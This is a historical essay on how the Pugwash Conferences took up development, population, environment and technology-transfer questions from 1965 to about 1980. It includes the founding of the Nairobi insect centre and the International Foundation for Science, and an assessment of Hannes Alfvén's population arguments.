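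The Pugwash conference in Venice in April 1965 was the first to divide its time openly between two subjects, with three working groups on international co-operation in science and two on disarmament. Discussion of the Vietnam War took up so much of the week that Pugwash conceded it might have held back other work, and the participants could agree only on a non-committal statement about the war. The science groups disagreed so little that the Continuing Committee published their reports in full.

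Two papers that Pugwash summarized afterwards drew different lessons from the deadlock over disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, the biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought it made scientific co-operation more important, particularly for the benefit of developing nations, because East and West could still make progress together there. Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament, wrote that Pugwash had had much less than full success in its chief purpose. He thought it should keep that purpose but try new methods. He wanted small groups of experts to study subjects such as accidental war and missile defence, and to publicize the results as widely as possible. Noel-Baker's proposal addressed the danger of nuclear war more directly, but Rabinowitch's was a better way to keep Soviet and American scientists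 working together when they could agree on little about weapons.

The next conference followed Rabinowitch's line. It opened in Addis Ababa on 29 December 1965 under the title "Science in Aid of Developing Countries", with a speech by Emperor Haile Selassie. Four of the five working groups dealt with development, covering education, the organization of research, aid, and specific problems such as food and water. The fifth discussed the security of poor countries.

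The committee had planned for most participants to come from developing countries. The conference drew 86 people from 31 countries, more than half of them new to Pugwash. Pugwash's printed list places 40 of them in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean or Asia (excluding Israel). Half of those 40 are listed under Ethiopia, but names such as Baxter, Gouin and Winid suggest that many of them were foreign teachers. Seven more participants worked for United Nations bodies, and some of these were African. Poor countries therefore supplied about half the participants at best, and each African country on the list except Ethiopia and Egypt had only one participant. The committee had also meant to invite four scientists from China, but none are on the list.

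The newsletter's report on the conference is initialled P. J. L., presumably for the British radiobiologist Patricia Lindop, who attended. She thought it was a useful lesson for people used to East–West negotiations to see how little the developing countries cared about such problems, which they considered "the luxury of the big powers". She saw hardly any ideological conflict in the discussions of development. She admitted that before the conference nobody had known whether Pugwash could add much, since many other technical conferences were discussing aid at a very high level. She thought the Pugwash approach had shed new light on many of the problems, though it was too soon to judge the effect.

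### Was development Pugwash's business?

At Udaipur the participants took up the Vienna Declaration's point about poverty and tension, and said that the gap between rich and poor countries was bound to threaten peace if it kept growing. *Stanford Pugwash Symposium on Science and Development*, a plan for a meeting that American members drew up in May 1970, traced this threat to the population explosion that basic medicine and sanitation had set off in poor countries, and to the expectations that modern communications had raised. Many of these members felt that the resulting split between North and South was as dangerous as the contest between East and West.

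Neither the Udaipur statement nor the Stanford plan offers evidence that the gap itself had caused wars. At Addis Ababa the security group discussed Vietnam, Rhodesia and the fighting between India and Pakistan. It named colonialism, foreign interference and colonial borders that divided tribes as dangers. The argument about expectations also poses a problem for anyone promoting development, because development includes schools and radios, which may raise expectations long before they raise incomes.

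Members also argued that the arms race was using up resources that poor countries needed. Participants at Udaipur estimated that if governments disarmed completely and gave a fifth or a quarter of the savings in aid, poor countries that planned well could roughly double their rate of growth. But nothing obliged governments to spend the savings that way, and the participants noted that some recent cuts in military spending had brought no increase in aid. One group at Addis Ababa concluded that aid alone could have only a marginal effect, because growth would depend largely on a country's own efforts.

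The argument about arms spending could even support Pauling. In its statement on Addis Ababa, the committee called it unrealistic to expect enough money for education and science in poor countries without very substantial disarmament. If so, a body with few resources should work on disarmament first. The participants at Udaipur had avoided this conclusion by insisting that aid should rise at once, whatever happened to disarmament. They may well have been right, but if aid did not depend on disarmament, poor countries' need for it gave a disarmament organization little reason to discuss it.

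The claim that scientists knew how to build up research was better supported. Many Pugwash members had run laboratories, and the Udaipur group cited studies that put Japan's return on agricultural research and education at 35 per cent a year or more over several decades. But such figures came from countries that already had the schools and industries to use research, and a poor country might not get the same return. Scientists who could run a good laboratory also did not necessarily know how to make a country richer. The Addis Ababa group on special problems, whose report Pugwash printed that April, said that natural and social scientists would have to work together to understand development.

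Pugwash also had many competitors. Beckman (2023) recounts in *Niche development* that the United Nations had declared the 1960s its Development Decade, held a conference on science for poor countries in 1963 and then appointed a committee to advise on the subject. The committee had so little money that it left room for others. The Americans who planned the Stanford meeting thought that scientists, unlike the official bodies, could contribute experience of co-operating across the Cold War divide. This was their best argument, since governments did compete for influence through aid. But a private meeting place is most useful when the two sides disagree, and they had hardly disagreed about development in Venice and Addis Ababa.

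### Smaller meetings on more subjects

After Addis Ababa, the annual conference returned to disarmament and European security at Sopot, Poland, in September 1966. Development might have remained a subject for occasional conferences if Pugwash had not changed how it held meetings.

The change came at Ronneby in September 1967, where about 200 people from more than 40 countries marked Pugwash's tenth anniversary. Pugwash had already given development one of the three plenary symposia in the provisional programme. During the week, a Committee on Future Activities recommended holding more small conferences on narrower topics, with better preparation and the aim of producing "new and publishable results". The conference accepted the idea enthusiastically, according to *Annual Report* (Feld, 1967), a letter to past American participants by Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute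 of Technology (MIT) who chaired the American committee.

National groups were to do much of the work, and some would take charge of a subject for years. The Czechoslovak group, for example, offered to host a small meeting every year, mainly on European security. The London office would co-ordinate the work, and Feld expected its budget to grow about fourfold.

Until then, a new subject had needed a working group at the annual conference, or the whole conference, which left less time for other subjects. Now one national group could hold a symposium on food while another held one on missiles, with different people at each. The papers in *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR* show that by March 1969 Feld was sending his colleagues a list of planned symposia along with that year's conference agenda. Hannes Alfvén, president of Pugwash by 1971, said that year in *The Pugwash Movement*, a lecture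 to a meeting of Nobel laureates, that there were usually about four symposia a year.

The reform was not designed for development. The biological weapons group had worked this way since 1964, and Noel-Baker had proposed something similar for nuclear weapons. But the reform let members put off deciding how much each subject mattered, since they could always hold another meeting if somebody would organize and pay for it. Alfvén reported good contacts in the developing countries, which by then had three of the seventeen seats on the Continuing Committee, the same number as the United States or the Soviet Union. Those seats gave them a say in the programme but did not provide the money to host a symposium.

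Support for work on development came from the United States. During 1966–67 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences appointed a Subcommittee on Development because, Feld reported, American participants were taking a growing interest in the subject. Rabinowitch chaired it. Four other members had been with him in Addis Ababa: the geochemist Harrison Brown, the oceanographer Roger Revelle, the anthropologist Wilton Dillon and Edwin Munger, a specialist on Africa. The remaining six were the *Bulletin* editor Ruth Adams, the geneticist Bentley Glass, the economist Theodore Schultz, Eugene Skolnikoff and Carroll Wilson of MIT, and Victor Rabinowitch, Eugene's son. Six of the eleven also sat on the main American Pugwash committee. The others, including Schultz, gave the subcommittee some of the expertise on economics and Africa that physicists lacked.

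Two meetings planned for 1970 show how the new system worked. One was a symposium on protein malnutrition, which Pugwash held in West Germany in May. An earlier working group in Addis Ababa had discussed the shortage of protein in poor countries' diets and suggested remedies such as adding synthetic amino acids to plant protein and growing edible micro-organisms on petroleum. *Overcoming Protein Malnutrition in Developing Countries* (Chandrasekhar, 1971), a review of the resulting book for an Indian nutrition journal, lists eleven countries, including India, Ceylon, Colombia, Jamaica and Cuba, along with three United Nations bodies. The symposium had the narrow topic, specialist audience and final publication that the reformers had asked for at Ronneby.

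The American subcommittee scheduled the other meeting for September at Stanford University, under the title "What can scientists do for development?" A working group at the Sochi conference in 1969 had asked the Americans to organize it, because it wanted Pugwash to discuss development more systematically. The subcommittee planned to invite about 20 scientists from rich countries and 20 from poor ones. Those from poor countries would speak first, describing their countries' main problems and the help they wanted from abroad. The question in the title was still open six years after Udaipur, but the organizers could point to some results, chiefly a research centre in Nairobi and a plan for an international science foundation.

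### An insect centre in Nairobi

At Ronneby, Carl Djerassi, an American chemist who had helped develop the contraceptive pill, proposed setting up advanced research centres in developing countries. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed his proposal in 1968. *RGXXI*, a guide to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' files on the project, describes what followed. Thomas Odhiambo, an insect physiologist at University College, Nairobi, read the article and wrote to Djerassi to suggest an institute for insect research in East Africa. John Voss, who ran the American Academy's office, and Victor Rabinowitch, who worked at the National Academy of Sciences, then took a plan for exploratory meetings to the American Pugwash committee.

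The organizers met in Boston in December 1968 and spent a week planning in Nairobi the next October. The International Centre of Insect Physiology and Ecology (ICIPE) opened on the Nairobi campus in 1970, with Odhiambo as director. Under the plan, twenty research directors from rich countries would guide the work and train Africans in advanced methods. The early money came from American foundations, the two American academies and the US Agency for International Development. Two Dutch universities paid for the first laboratory, and the United Nations Development Programme made a large grant in 1972.

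icipe's own account, *Our History*, traces the idea for the centre to an article that *Science* asked Odhiambo to write in 1967. He argued that Africa had too few scientists and too little money, and should concentrate its efforts in a few centres of excellence, including one for insects. The account says that Djerassi was among the idea's supporters and that 21 national academies became sponsors, but it does not mention Pugwash. On its fiftieth anniversary, icipe (2020) again named Odhiambo as the founder.

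The two accounts are compatible. Odhiambo and Djerassi seem to have reached similar ideas in the same year, and Djerassi's article gave Odhiambo someone to write to. Pugwash provided the occasion for Djerassi's proposal, and its American committee a route to the academies. Beckman calls the proposal the accepted impetus for the centre, though perhaps not the only factor. Odhiambo might have found backers anyway, since many American scientists read *Science*. But the people who organized the meetings and raised the money came largely from the Pugwash circle. Wilson, of the Subcommittee on Development, chaired the American committee for the centre from 1970 to 1978.

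The centre's headquarters were at first rented wooden barracks, and its first postdoctoral researcher worked in a garage that flooded when it rained. The centre now has more than 400 staff, and most of its scientists are African. It studies mosquitoes, crop pests and bees, among other subjects.

### A foundation in Stockholm

The International Foundation for Science's connection with Pugwash goes back to 1965, when a working group in Venice recommended a foundation to help scientists whose countries could not adequately support research. The foundation would fund individual scientists, chosen for their achievements and promise, rather than nations or programmes. The group hoped for money from the World Bank and sponsorship from UNESCO. The 1970 Stanford plan credits Revelle with the proposal.

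Little came of the scheme for four years. Then Revelle and the physicist Robert Marshak presented a similar one at Sochi and revised it with Abdus Salam, the Pakistani physicist whose institute in Trieste had hosted the preparations for the Venice conference. In April 1970 Voss and a colleague took it to the United Nations committee that advised on science for development. Two visitors from the Swedish academy of engineering attended the meeting and left with the job of organizing a conference on the scheme.

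Beckman reconstructs the rest from the foundation's archives. In July 1970, 32 people representing 16 academies and scientific organizations met at a hotel outside Stockholm and agreed on the outline of a fund that would give grants to talented individuals on the advice of other scientists. For the next year and a half, the organizers quarrelled over whether it should belong to the United Nations system. Pierre Auger, the French physicist who was chairman, wanted close ties with UNESCO. The Swedes feared bureaucracy and privately called UNESCO's involvement a "take over bid". In December 1971 the organizing committee voted for independence, and Auger resigned. The organizers had hoped for at least 15 founding members but launched the foundation with 14, in Stockholm on 26 May 1972.

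The foundation acknowledges Pugwash more readily than the insect centre does. *To foster original Research and Scientific growth*, its profile for IYBSSD 2022, an international year of basic science, traces the foundation's beginnings to the Venice conference. Beckman also reports that most accounts start with the Pugwash conferences of the 1960s. *RG XXI*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to its papers on the foundation, dates the work from 1969, credits the success of the Nairobi centre as the inspiration and does not mention Pugwash. This account is hard to reconcile with the Venice report, which recommended such a foundation two years before Djerassi spoke at Ronneby.

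Pugwash therefore has a good claim to the idea of the foundation, and the principle of backing individual scientists survived from 1965 to the final plan. Its claim to have created the institution is much weaker, because the Swedish academies organized the founding conference and the Swedish government supplied much of the money. The hoped-for support from the World Bank never came. The Americans had chosen Sweden partly to make the project look less American. The organizers tried hard to bring Russians to the 1970 meeting but failed. Beckman finds that the foundation was mainly a Northern and Western initiative in its early years, so it owed little to the East-West co-operation that Pugwash had offered as its special contribution to development.

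## Population, energy and the environment, 1969 to 1975

Pugwash almost took up the environment in 1969. In *Proposals for Sochi agenda*, on 3 February, Feld (1969) asked the American committee for its views on five topics for that autumn's conference in Sochi, in the Soviet Union. Four covered disarmament, the settlement of disputes, co-operation to reduce tension, and technology for development. The fifth was the quality of the environment, under which Feld listed air and water pollution, the depletion of natural resources, weather modification, and new international machinery for controlling the side effects of technology.

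Two months earlier, the United Nations had accepted a Swedish proposal for a conference on the human environment, which met in Stockholm in June 1972. A discussion at Sochi would have given Pugwash members more than two and a half years to influence the governments preparing for the Stockholm conference.

But when the executive committee drew up the agenda in Moscow at the end of February, it gave the environment no working group. Participants would discuss it only in the closing session, as a possible topic for future symposia, and by late May it was no longer on that session's agenda either. Feld reported on the Moscow meeting without giving a reason. The new agenda included the wars in Vietnam and Nigeria, and Czechoslovakia, which Soviet troops had invaded the previous August. Those subjects probably looked more urgent.

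Population growth stayed on the agenda as part of development, and the committee later added power supplies for poor countries. In April 1969, 32 people from 14 countries also met in London for a symposium devoted to the economics of energy production, especially nuclear power. Its agenda included pollution and the danger that some regions would use up their fuel too quickly. The organizers had narrowed the agenda after the Americans and others criticized an earlier draft.

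Pugwash gave population more time at its next conference, at Fontana, Wisconsin, in September 1970. Alfvén, its president, later told members that this was the first time they had discussed the subject, although Djerassi had presented a paper on contraceptive research at Sochi. Alfvén also called the Fontana discussion "too biased and too superficial". He wanted Pugwash to treat population growth as a threat to the whole world, not just as a problem for poor countries.

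Ninety-seven scientists from 31 countries met in August 1971 at Sinaia, in the Romanian mountains, for a conference titled "Problems of World Security, Environment, and Development". Environmental pollution now had a working group, two and a half years after Feld had proposed the subject.

### Alfvén answers the critics

Alfvén was a plasma physicist who had won the Nobel Prize in 1970. In *The Population Problem* (1971), a working paper for Sinaia, he listed seven objections to an early proposal to give population a high priority, and argued that none was valid.

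Some critics expected births to fall without any special effort as people became richer, as had apparently happened in Europe. Alfvén answered that nobody had proved that income was the cause, rather than education or some other social change. Poor countries might also never get rich enough, because in most of them production was growing hardly faster than population. He also cited the United States, which was very rich but whose population, in the view of a growing number of people, was still growing too fast. That example became less convincing the next year, when American fertility fell below replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman. Later evidence gave more support to his doubt that income explained everything, since births fell steeply in many countries that were still poor.

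Others relied on the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice. Alfvén replied that no finite increase in food could keep up with a population that grew without limit. Better crops could only postpone a catastrophe, as the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had himself warned. Alfvén was right, but the delay proved more valuable than he expected, because births fell in the meantime.

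He answered those who thought that people's habits changed too slowly by citing Japan, where a determined policy had cut a very high birth rate to one of the world's lowest in five or ten years. Japan's birth rate did halve between 1947 and 1957, at first largely through abortion. His other example was a promising vasectomy campaign in Bombay, which looks less promising now because the Indian government sterilized about eight million people in 1976–77, many under pressure. In his opening speech at Sinaia, Alfvén saw a contradiction between letting every family have as many children as it liked and giving every child a right to food, care and education, but he did not explain how far a government might go to resolve it.

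Some people apparently welcomed population growth because they thought it would help bring down obsolete social systems. Alfvén thought this unlikely, since hungry and uneducated people were usually too passive to start a revolution. If he was right, population growth might not threaten political stability, and some critics had said that Pugwash should ignore it for that reason. Alfvén conceded that they could be right about stability, but replied that Pugwash could not be content with a stable world and must also try to ensure that everyone had "at least a minimum of food and happiness".

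This was a large concession, because participants at Udaipur had justified work on poverty by saying that poverty endangered peace. Alfvén was willing to drop the link with war and treat misery as a sufficient reason, seventeen years before the Pugwash Council did something similar at Dagomys. The same reasoning would have justified work on malaria or housing, and it did not depend on anything Pugwash was especially good at.

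Alfvén's better argument began with the observation that national, racial and religious groups have nothing against birth control for other groups but object to it for their own members, for fear that the others will outgrow them. He thought this attitude was related to the driving force of the arms race. If he was right, each group would want some assurance that its rivals were also limiting their growth, a problem Pugwash members had spent years on in connection with missiles. Alfvén did not develop the argument and wrote only that Pugwash had to study the matter.

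Alfvén offered a simple model of why rulers might want more people. In a country with N people, an average standard of living L and a national income I, the rulers have a surplus P = I − LN to spend on armies, factories or education after supporting the population. Alfvén assumed that I = A + BN, where A is income that does not depend on the number of people and B is what each additional person produces. The surplus is then P = A + (B − L)N. In an empty farming country, where a newcomer can clear new land, B may be larger than L, so more people make the state stronger. Where the land is full or machines do most of the work, B may be close to zero, so each additional person reduces the surplus by about L.

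Alfvén suspected that the rulers of some crowded countries still thought as if they had land to spare, and that a clear explanation might change their minds. The model is crude, and he asked others to find out how far it applied to real countries. But it suited Pugwash, whose members could put the argument to governments privately.

### Were other organizations enough?

The most practical objection was that other organizations already worked on population. Alfvén replied that critics could say the same of anything Pugwash did, including its work on the arms race, which the United Nations was also supposed to address. Pugwash existed because its members believed they could help official bodies and sometimes do things those bodies could not. He argued that the population organizations had achieved very little, so somebody needed to try new approaches, though he expected some of the organizations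 to resent it.

He was right that their results were disappointing. Kessler and Standley (1973), of the WHO's human reproduction unit, reported that even in Singapore, Taiwan and Korea no more than a quarter of women had adopted family planning through government programmes. Analysts disagreed about whether the programmes or wider social changes had caused the fall in births there.

But the failure of large organizations did not show that a small one would do better. The International Planned Parenthood Federation had member associations in 79 countries, and the Ford Foundation spent about $100 million on research into human reproduction during the 1960s. According to Feld's figures, Pugwash's central office ran on $10,000 to $15,000 a year in 1967.

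On weapons, Pugwash could offer private talks between scientists whose governments distrusted one another. Alfvén did not identify a comparable advantage on population, and his own explanation of why aid programmes failed weakened his case. He wrote that foreigners had great difficulty introducing family planning, that the initiative had to come from inside each country, and that any foreign helpers should speak the language and include anthropologists. Pugwash's national groups might persuade their own governments to act, but an international conference of scientists could do little of the work he described.

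### The arithmetic of growth

To critics who thought that population growth was not very serious, Alfvén gave a mathematical answer. If a population of N₀ people grows at a constant rate a, then after T years it will be

N = N₀ exp(aT).

The growth rate that multiplies a population by b in T years is a = (ln b)/T. Alfvén put the current rate at 0.023, or 2.3 per cent a year. At that rate a population doubles in 0.693/0.023, or about 30 years, and grows tenfold in about 100. In 500 years it would grow roughly 100,000-fold. With 3.7 billion people alive in the early 1970s, that would mean nearly three people for every square metre of land.

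For comparison, Alfvén gave 0.0007 as the rate at which a population would grow tenfold in 1,000 years. The correct figure is (ln 10)/1000, or about 0.0023. A rate of 0.0007 would only double the population in that time, so he or his typist had probably confused two examples. The error does not affect his conclusion. Even at 0.0023, a population would grow ten-billion-fold in 10,000 years, so the average rate over human history must have been very close to zero. Growth at the rate of the 1960s therefore could not continue. Alfvén considered it an open question whether growth would end in a catastrophe or a gradual levelling off, how many people there would be by then, and whether it would stop without deliberate action.

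He did not predict a figure for any particular year, but by his formula, growth at 0.023 from 1971 would have produced about 13 billion people by 2026. His rate was a little high. The astronomer von Hoerner, who used the same formula a few years later, put it at 0.020, which gives about 11 billion. The population in the middle of 2026 was 8.3 billion, according to the UN-based figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), and was growing by 0.83 per cent a year. At that rate, it would double in about 84 years.

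The world's population will probably never double again. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent and expects it in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion, with a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a colleague project an earlier peak of about 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026). They find that fertility is falling in poor countries as well as rich ones, and in societies of very different religions and politics.

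Alfvén was therefore right that rapid growth could not last. But he also wrote that it would create an intolerable situation unless it stopped very soon, and in 1971 he saw no sign of a slowdown, although the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s. The population has more than doubled since then without the general catastrophe he feared, and it seems to be levelling off. Family planning programmes contributed to the slowdown, but so did schooling, urban life and better child survival, so the critics who expected social change to reduce births were at least partly right.

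### What Pugwash recommended at Sinaia

The working groups on the environment and on development discussed population in a joint session chaired by Djerassi. Afterwards the Continuing Committee called for more research on contraceptives in both rich and poor countries. It wanted people everywhere to learn about existing methods and have free access to them. Since this would take time, it also wanted abortion legalized as a supplementary measure. Finally, it suggested exploring the idea of an international centre in the Congo for breeding apes and studying their reproduction, because it considered the higher apes the only relevant animals for testing contraceptives.

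Alfvén reported that nobody had objected, although the participants came from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and developing countries as well as the West. He admitted that they had disagreed about the social and economic causes of population growth. The committee explained in its statement that the group had kept to the practical side of fertility control and had not discussed the "broad socio-economic aspects". Leaving out the causes made it easier to agree, because communist governments tended to blame poverty on the social system rather than on the number of people. Alfvén also circulated a version of the statement that described population growth as an "alarming threat" instead of the "very serious problem" in the committee's own text.

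Recommending legal abortion in Romania took some courage, because Nicolae Ceaușescu's government had banned it for most women in 1966 to raise the birth rate. The ban lasted until his fall in 1989. The United States legalized abortion in 1973 and France in 1975, after long domestic legal and political battles in which Pugwash played no visible part. Contraception became more widely available over the following decades, mainly through governments and the large population agencies. Pugwash's statement the year after the recommendation no longer included the call for legal abortion or the plan for an ape centre.

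### The population group at Oxford

The committee decided at Sinaia that the 1972 Oxford conference should have a working group on population. The Swedish Pugwash organization set up a study group under Birgitta Linnér to prepare for it. Linnér and colleagues (1972) identified a gap in the Sinaia recommendations. Contraception lets couples have the number of children they want, but if they want many, the population can grow even in a country with excellent family planning. The study group wanted governments to decide what population would be best for their countries and adopt policies to reach it. It asked every national Pugwash group to study the matter and press its government to act.

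The Swedish group also estimated how many people the world could feed. It assumed that all the land on Earth, including deserts and mountains, could produce 7.5 tonnes of plant matter per hectare, and that people could eat a quarter of it. That would provide about 25 billion tonnes of food a year, enough for 60 billion people on a mostly vegetarian diet. The group did not believe this was achievable, but thought food production might double or triple with an incredible effort, most of which would fall on the poorest countries. Farmers have since managed an increase on that scale. The group also quoted the UN's lowest population projection for the year 2000, 6.1 billion. The actual figure was just under 6.2 billion.

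Kerstin Alfvén, Hannes Alfvén's wife and a member of the group, had visited China in March 1972 to look at family planning. There were no official birth rates, so she estimated them for a commune near Shanghai from the number of children in its schools. She found that the commune had at least 44 births a year per 1,000 people in the late 1950s and 31 in the early 1960s, compared with 16 in 1971. Contraceptives, abortion and sterilization were free, and officials told her that nobody was forced to use them.

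She rightly warned that it was dangerous to generalize from so few visits. In May 1972 a Chinese delegate told the UN's Economic and Social Council that the country's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year. With 16 births per 1,000 people, it could have grown by at most 1.6 per cent, even if nobody died. The places she saw must have had much lower birth rates than the rest of the country, though births fell steeply across China during the 1970s. The government imposed its one-child policy at the end of the decade, and coercion became widespread.

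At Oxford, the working group on resources and population tried to satisfy both sides of the earlier argument. It recommended faster development and slower population growth, and recognized that each affected the other. The group wrote that technology could provide a comfortable life for everyone, and that from that point of view poverty was "inexcusable". It asked scientists to study contraception, migration to cities, pollution and the effect of population growth on world tensions, the last of which Alfvén had been willing to leave aside.

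Their main proposal was an international population centre in Stockholm, which would be independent of governments, as SIPRI was, and close to the WHO's research centre at the Karolinska Institute. Scientists in rich countries usually developed contraceptives first and offered them later to poor countries, where they often proved unsuitable. At the new centre, social scientists who knew a country well would first work out what its people were likely to accept, and biologists would then develop the methods. National academies would run the centre together, on the model of the insect centre in Nairobi.

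The proposed population centre was a sensible answer to Alfvén's complaint about foreign aid workers, but no such centre seems to have opened. A conference supported the idea but named nobody to carry it through, whereas the Nairobi project had a scientist in Nairobi who badly wanted it and a group of Americans who spent two years organizing it.

The Oxford conference also set general rules for choosing subjects. Disarmament would remain the main concern. Pugwash would take up other topics if they were open to scientific analysis, if its advice could come in time to affect events, and if they were "not being dealt with through conventional channels" (Pugwash, 1972). The last condition closely resembled the objection that Alfvén had rejected a year earlier, and would have excluded population if applied strictly.

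Governments soon took over the subject at the UN World Population Conference, held in August 1974 in Bucharest, about a hundred kilometres from Sinaia. Many developing countries argued there that economic development would do more than birth control to reduce population growth. The resolutions in the UN's report also covered decolonization and apartheid. Leaving politics out, as the scientists had done at Sinaia, was no longer a way to reach agreement.

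### Pugwash and the Stockholm conference

There is little evidence that Pugwash influenced the environmental diplomacy around Stockholm. The Stockholm organizers' hardest problem was to persuade poor countries that environmental protection was not a plan to keep them poor. A panel of experts worked on this at Founex, Switzerland, in June 1971, two months before the Pugwash conference at Sinaia. In the introduction to the United Nations' collection of basic documents, *In Defence of the Earth*, the editors credit the Founex meeting with making it obvious that development and environment were two sides of the same coin. Pugwash paired the two words in the title of its conference, but the diplomats had already linked them. After Stockholm, the *Bulletin* of IUCN, the international conservation union, reported that developing countries found the philosophy of "no growth" absolutely unacceptable.

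Other scientists had also spoken earlier and more forcefully. In 1971 the pacifist organization Dai Dong circulated a declaration signed by some 2,200 scientists. According to Dai Dong's *Menton statement* (1971), a child born in the United States would consume at least twenty times as much as one born in India and cause about fifty times as much pollution. Measured by environmental impact, the industrial countries were therefore the most crowded. The environment group at Sinaia made the same point more mildly, warning about further population growth in the countries that already polluted most.

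The Soviet Union and most of its allies boycotted the Stockholm conference because East Germany could not take part on equal terms. This gave Pugwash a possible opening, since it had members in all these countries and had held a symposium in Leipzig in 1971. Three months after Stockholm, participants at Oxford suggested that Pugwash concentrate on environmental problems where its political position was useful, and gave the Baltic Sea as a very good example. Both German states, Poland and the Soviet Union were among the countries polluting it. Participants wanted exchanges of information and agreed limits on discharges, and hoped to connect this work with preparations for the European Security Conference.

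In March 1974, all seven Baltic states signed a convention in Helsinki to protect the sea. It covered much of what the Oxford group had asked for, but this does not show that Pugwash brought it about. The two Germanies had recognized each other in the meantime, which removed the main political obstacle, and Finland had led the negotiations.

Pugwash was also late in proposing an international energy institute. Participants at Oxford argued that energy was a global problem with political and environmental aspects, and that an institute could look for a uniform way to stop the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Three weeks after the meeting ended, scientific organizations from twelve countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, which American and Soviet representatives had been discussing since 1967. The institute soon began a large East–West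 study of energy.

The group did better on environmental questions that overlapped with war. It warned that storing nuclear waste as concentrated liquid in underground tanks, the usual method, was safe in normal conditions but not if the tanks were bombed in a conventional war. It wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency or the new energy institute to study the consequences of a major reactor accident. It also condemned the destruction of forests with defoliants.

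At Oxford, the disarmament group took up weather modification, which Feld had put under the environment in 1969. The group proposed a treaty to ban its use in war, and governments signed one in 1977. The American senator Claiborne Pell had proposed such a treaty six months before Oxford, so Pugwash was again not the first. But the problem was now of a kind familiar to Pugwash, a new weapon that two rival governments might agree to give up.

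Discussion of energy also led back to weapons. The disarmament group at Oxford expected nuclear power to spread large quantities of plutonium around the world within ten or twenty years. It saw little use for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and thought that a country planning one was probably looking for an excuse to acquire a bomb. In May 1974, seven months after the oil crisis had made nuclear power more attractive, India exploded a plutonium device and described it as peaceful. Pugwash kept energy on its programme for 1977, in a working group with resources and population. It listed the effects of peaceful nuclear energy separately, alongside the arms trade and military spending.

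## The attempt to shape United Nations policy on science for development, 1974 to 1980

By 1974 Pugwash members had helped to start an insect research centre in Nairobi and a foundation for scientists in poor countries. They then tried to write rules for how rich countries shared technology and research with poor ones, and to get the United Nations to adopt them. In 1974 they drafted a code of conduct for sales of technology. In 1978 they wrote guidelines for scientific co-operation, to influence a UN conference in Vienna in August 1979.

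### A code for selling technology

Technology transfer means passing technical knowledge to people elsewhere who want to use it. For example, a company may license a patent, or build a factory abroad and train the staff. In the early 1970s many poor countries complained that sellers charged too much and imposed unfair conditions, such as forbidding the buyer to export what it made.

They took the complaint to UNCTAD, the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development. The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, wanted a legally binding international code of conduct. The Western industrial countries wanted a voluntary code or none at all. The STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago* quotes a 2009 interview with Geoffrey Oldham, a British science policy specialist who worked with Pugwash. He said that Pugwash drafted a code and gave it to UNCTAD's staff in the hope of breaking the deadlock.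 The Western countries rejected it, and an unproductive debate went on for almost ten years.

The Swiss national group held the workshop on the code in Geneva in April 1974, according to a later Pugwash list of activities. In July, governments at UNCTAD told a group of experts to draft a separate outline code. Kaplan, who took over Pugwash in 1976, said in his first *Report of the Director-General* that the Pugwash code had "laid the basis" for the UN negotiations. There is some support for this from an outsider, Blair, whose *United Nations International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology*, the outline of a talk from about 1979, lists the "Pugwash code" first among meetings and drafts, ahead of UNCTAD's own.

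Pugwash had meant its first draft as a compromise, but the experts from 43 countries who met in May 1975 could not agree on a single outline. UNCTAD (1975) published two rival proposals and a separate statement by the socialist countries of Eastern Europe. After the Western countries rejected the Pugwash draft, it could help only the other side.

The negotiations broke down in June 1985, the journalist Raghavan (1985) reported from Geneva in *United Nations*. Delegates had worked until four on a Saturday morning on a chapter listing practices that sellers of technology should avoid. The Western countries refused to apply it to dealings between a multinational company and its own subsidiaries. Their argument was reasonable, since a parent and its subsidiary have the same owner and neither needs protection from the other. But a great deal of technology reached poor countries this way, and an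 exemption would have left the code with much less to govern. Sources in the Group of 77 said that the Netherlands, Britain and the United States had resisted any compromise that made companies obey the host country's laws.

Pugwash was still trying to revive the code in October 1990, when about 25 people from 13 countries met in Turin. Raghavan (1990), in *Pugwash for "Proper Balance" Between IPRs and Global Welfare*, reports that they asked UNCTAD to restart the talks and urged developing countries to use the draft among themselves in the meantime. But by then Western governments were using world trade talks to seek stronger patent protection, which the Turin participants saw as the opposite of the code's purpose. The trade talks produced an agreement on patents and other intellectual property in 1994, and governments never adopted the code.

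Several developing countries nevertheless took ideas from UNCTAD's draft for their own laws, and companies reported consulting it when they negotiated contracts. After years of bargaining, it is hard to say how much of the draft still came from Pugwash.

### From transfer to self-reliance

Pugwash members were coming to doubt technology transfer itself while diplomats argued about its terms. At the Aulanko conference in 1973 they concluded that their earlier assumptions about scientific co-operation had been wrong, and decided to look at self-reliance instead. In June 1975, 20 people from Africa, Asia, Latin America, North America and Europe met in Dar es Salaam to discuss it. Tanzania was an obvious place to meet because President Nyerere had made self-reliance national policy in 1967. Pugwash (1977) published the papers in New Delhi as *Pugwash on Self-Reliance*.

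Participants at the next annual conference, in Madras in January 1976, described self-reliance as "a national capacity for autonomous decision-making and implementation". A self-reliant country could still use foreign technology, but it would be able to work out what it needed, buy it on fair terms, adapt it and eventually develop its own. A modern factory did not give a country this capacity if the country still depended on foreign engineers for repairs.

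This was a better account of the problem than the one Pugwash had started with, but it did not suit small countries, many of which could never train specialists in every field. Members therefore also recommended "collective self-reliance", in which neighbouring countries would share research centres and training. This required neighbours to stay on good terms, but the East African Community collapsed in 1977 even though its members, Tanzania, Kenya and Uganda, already shared a university tradition, railways and an airline.

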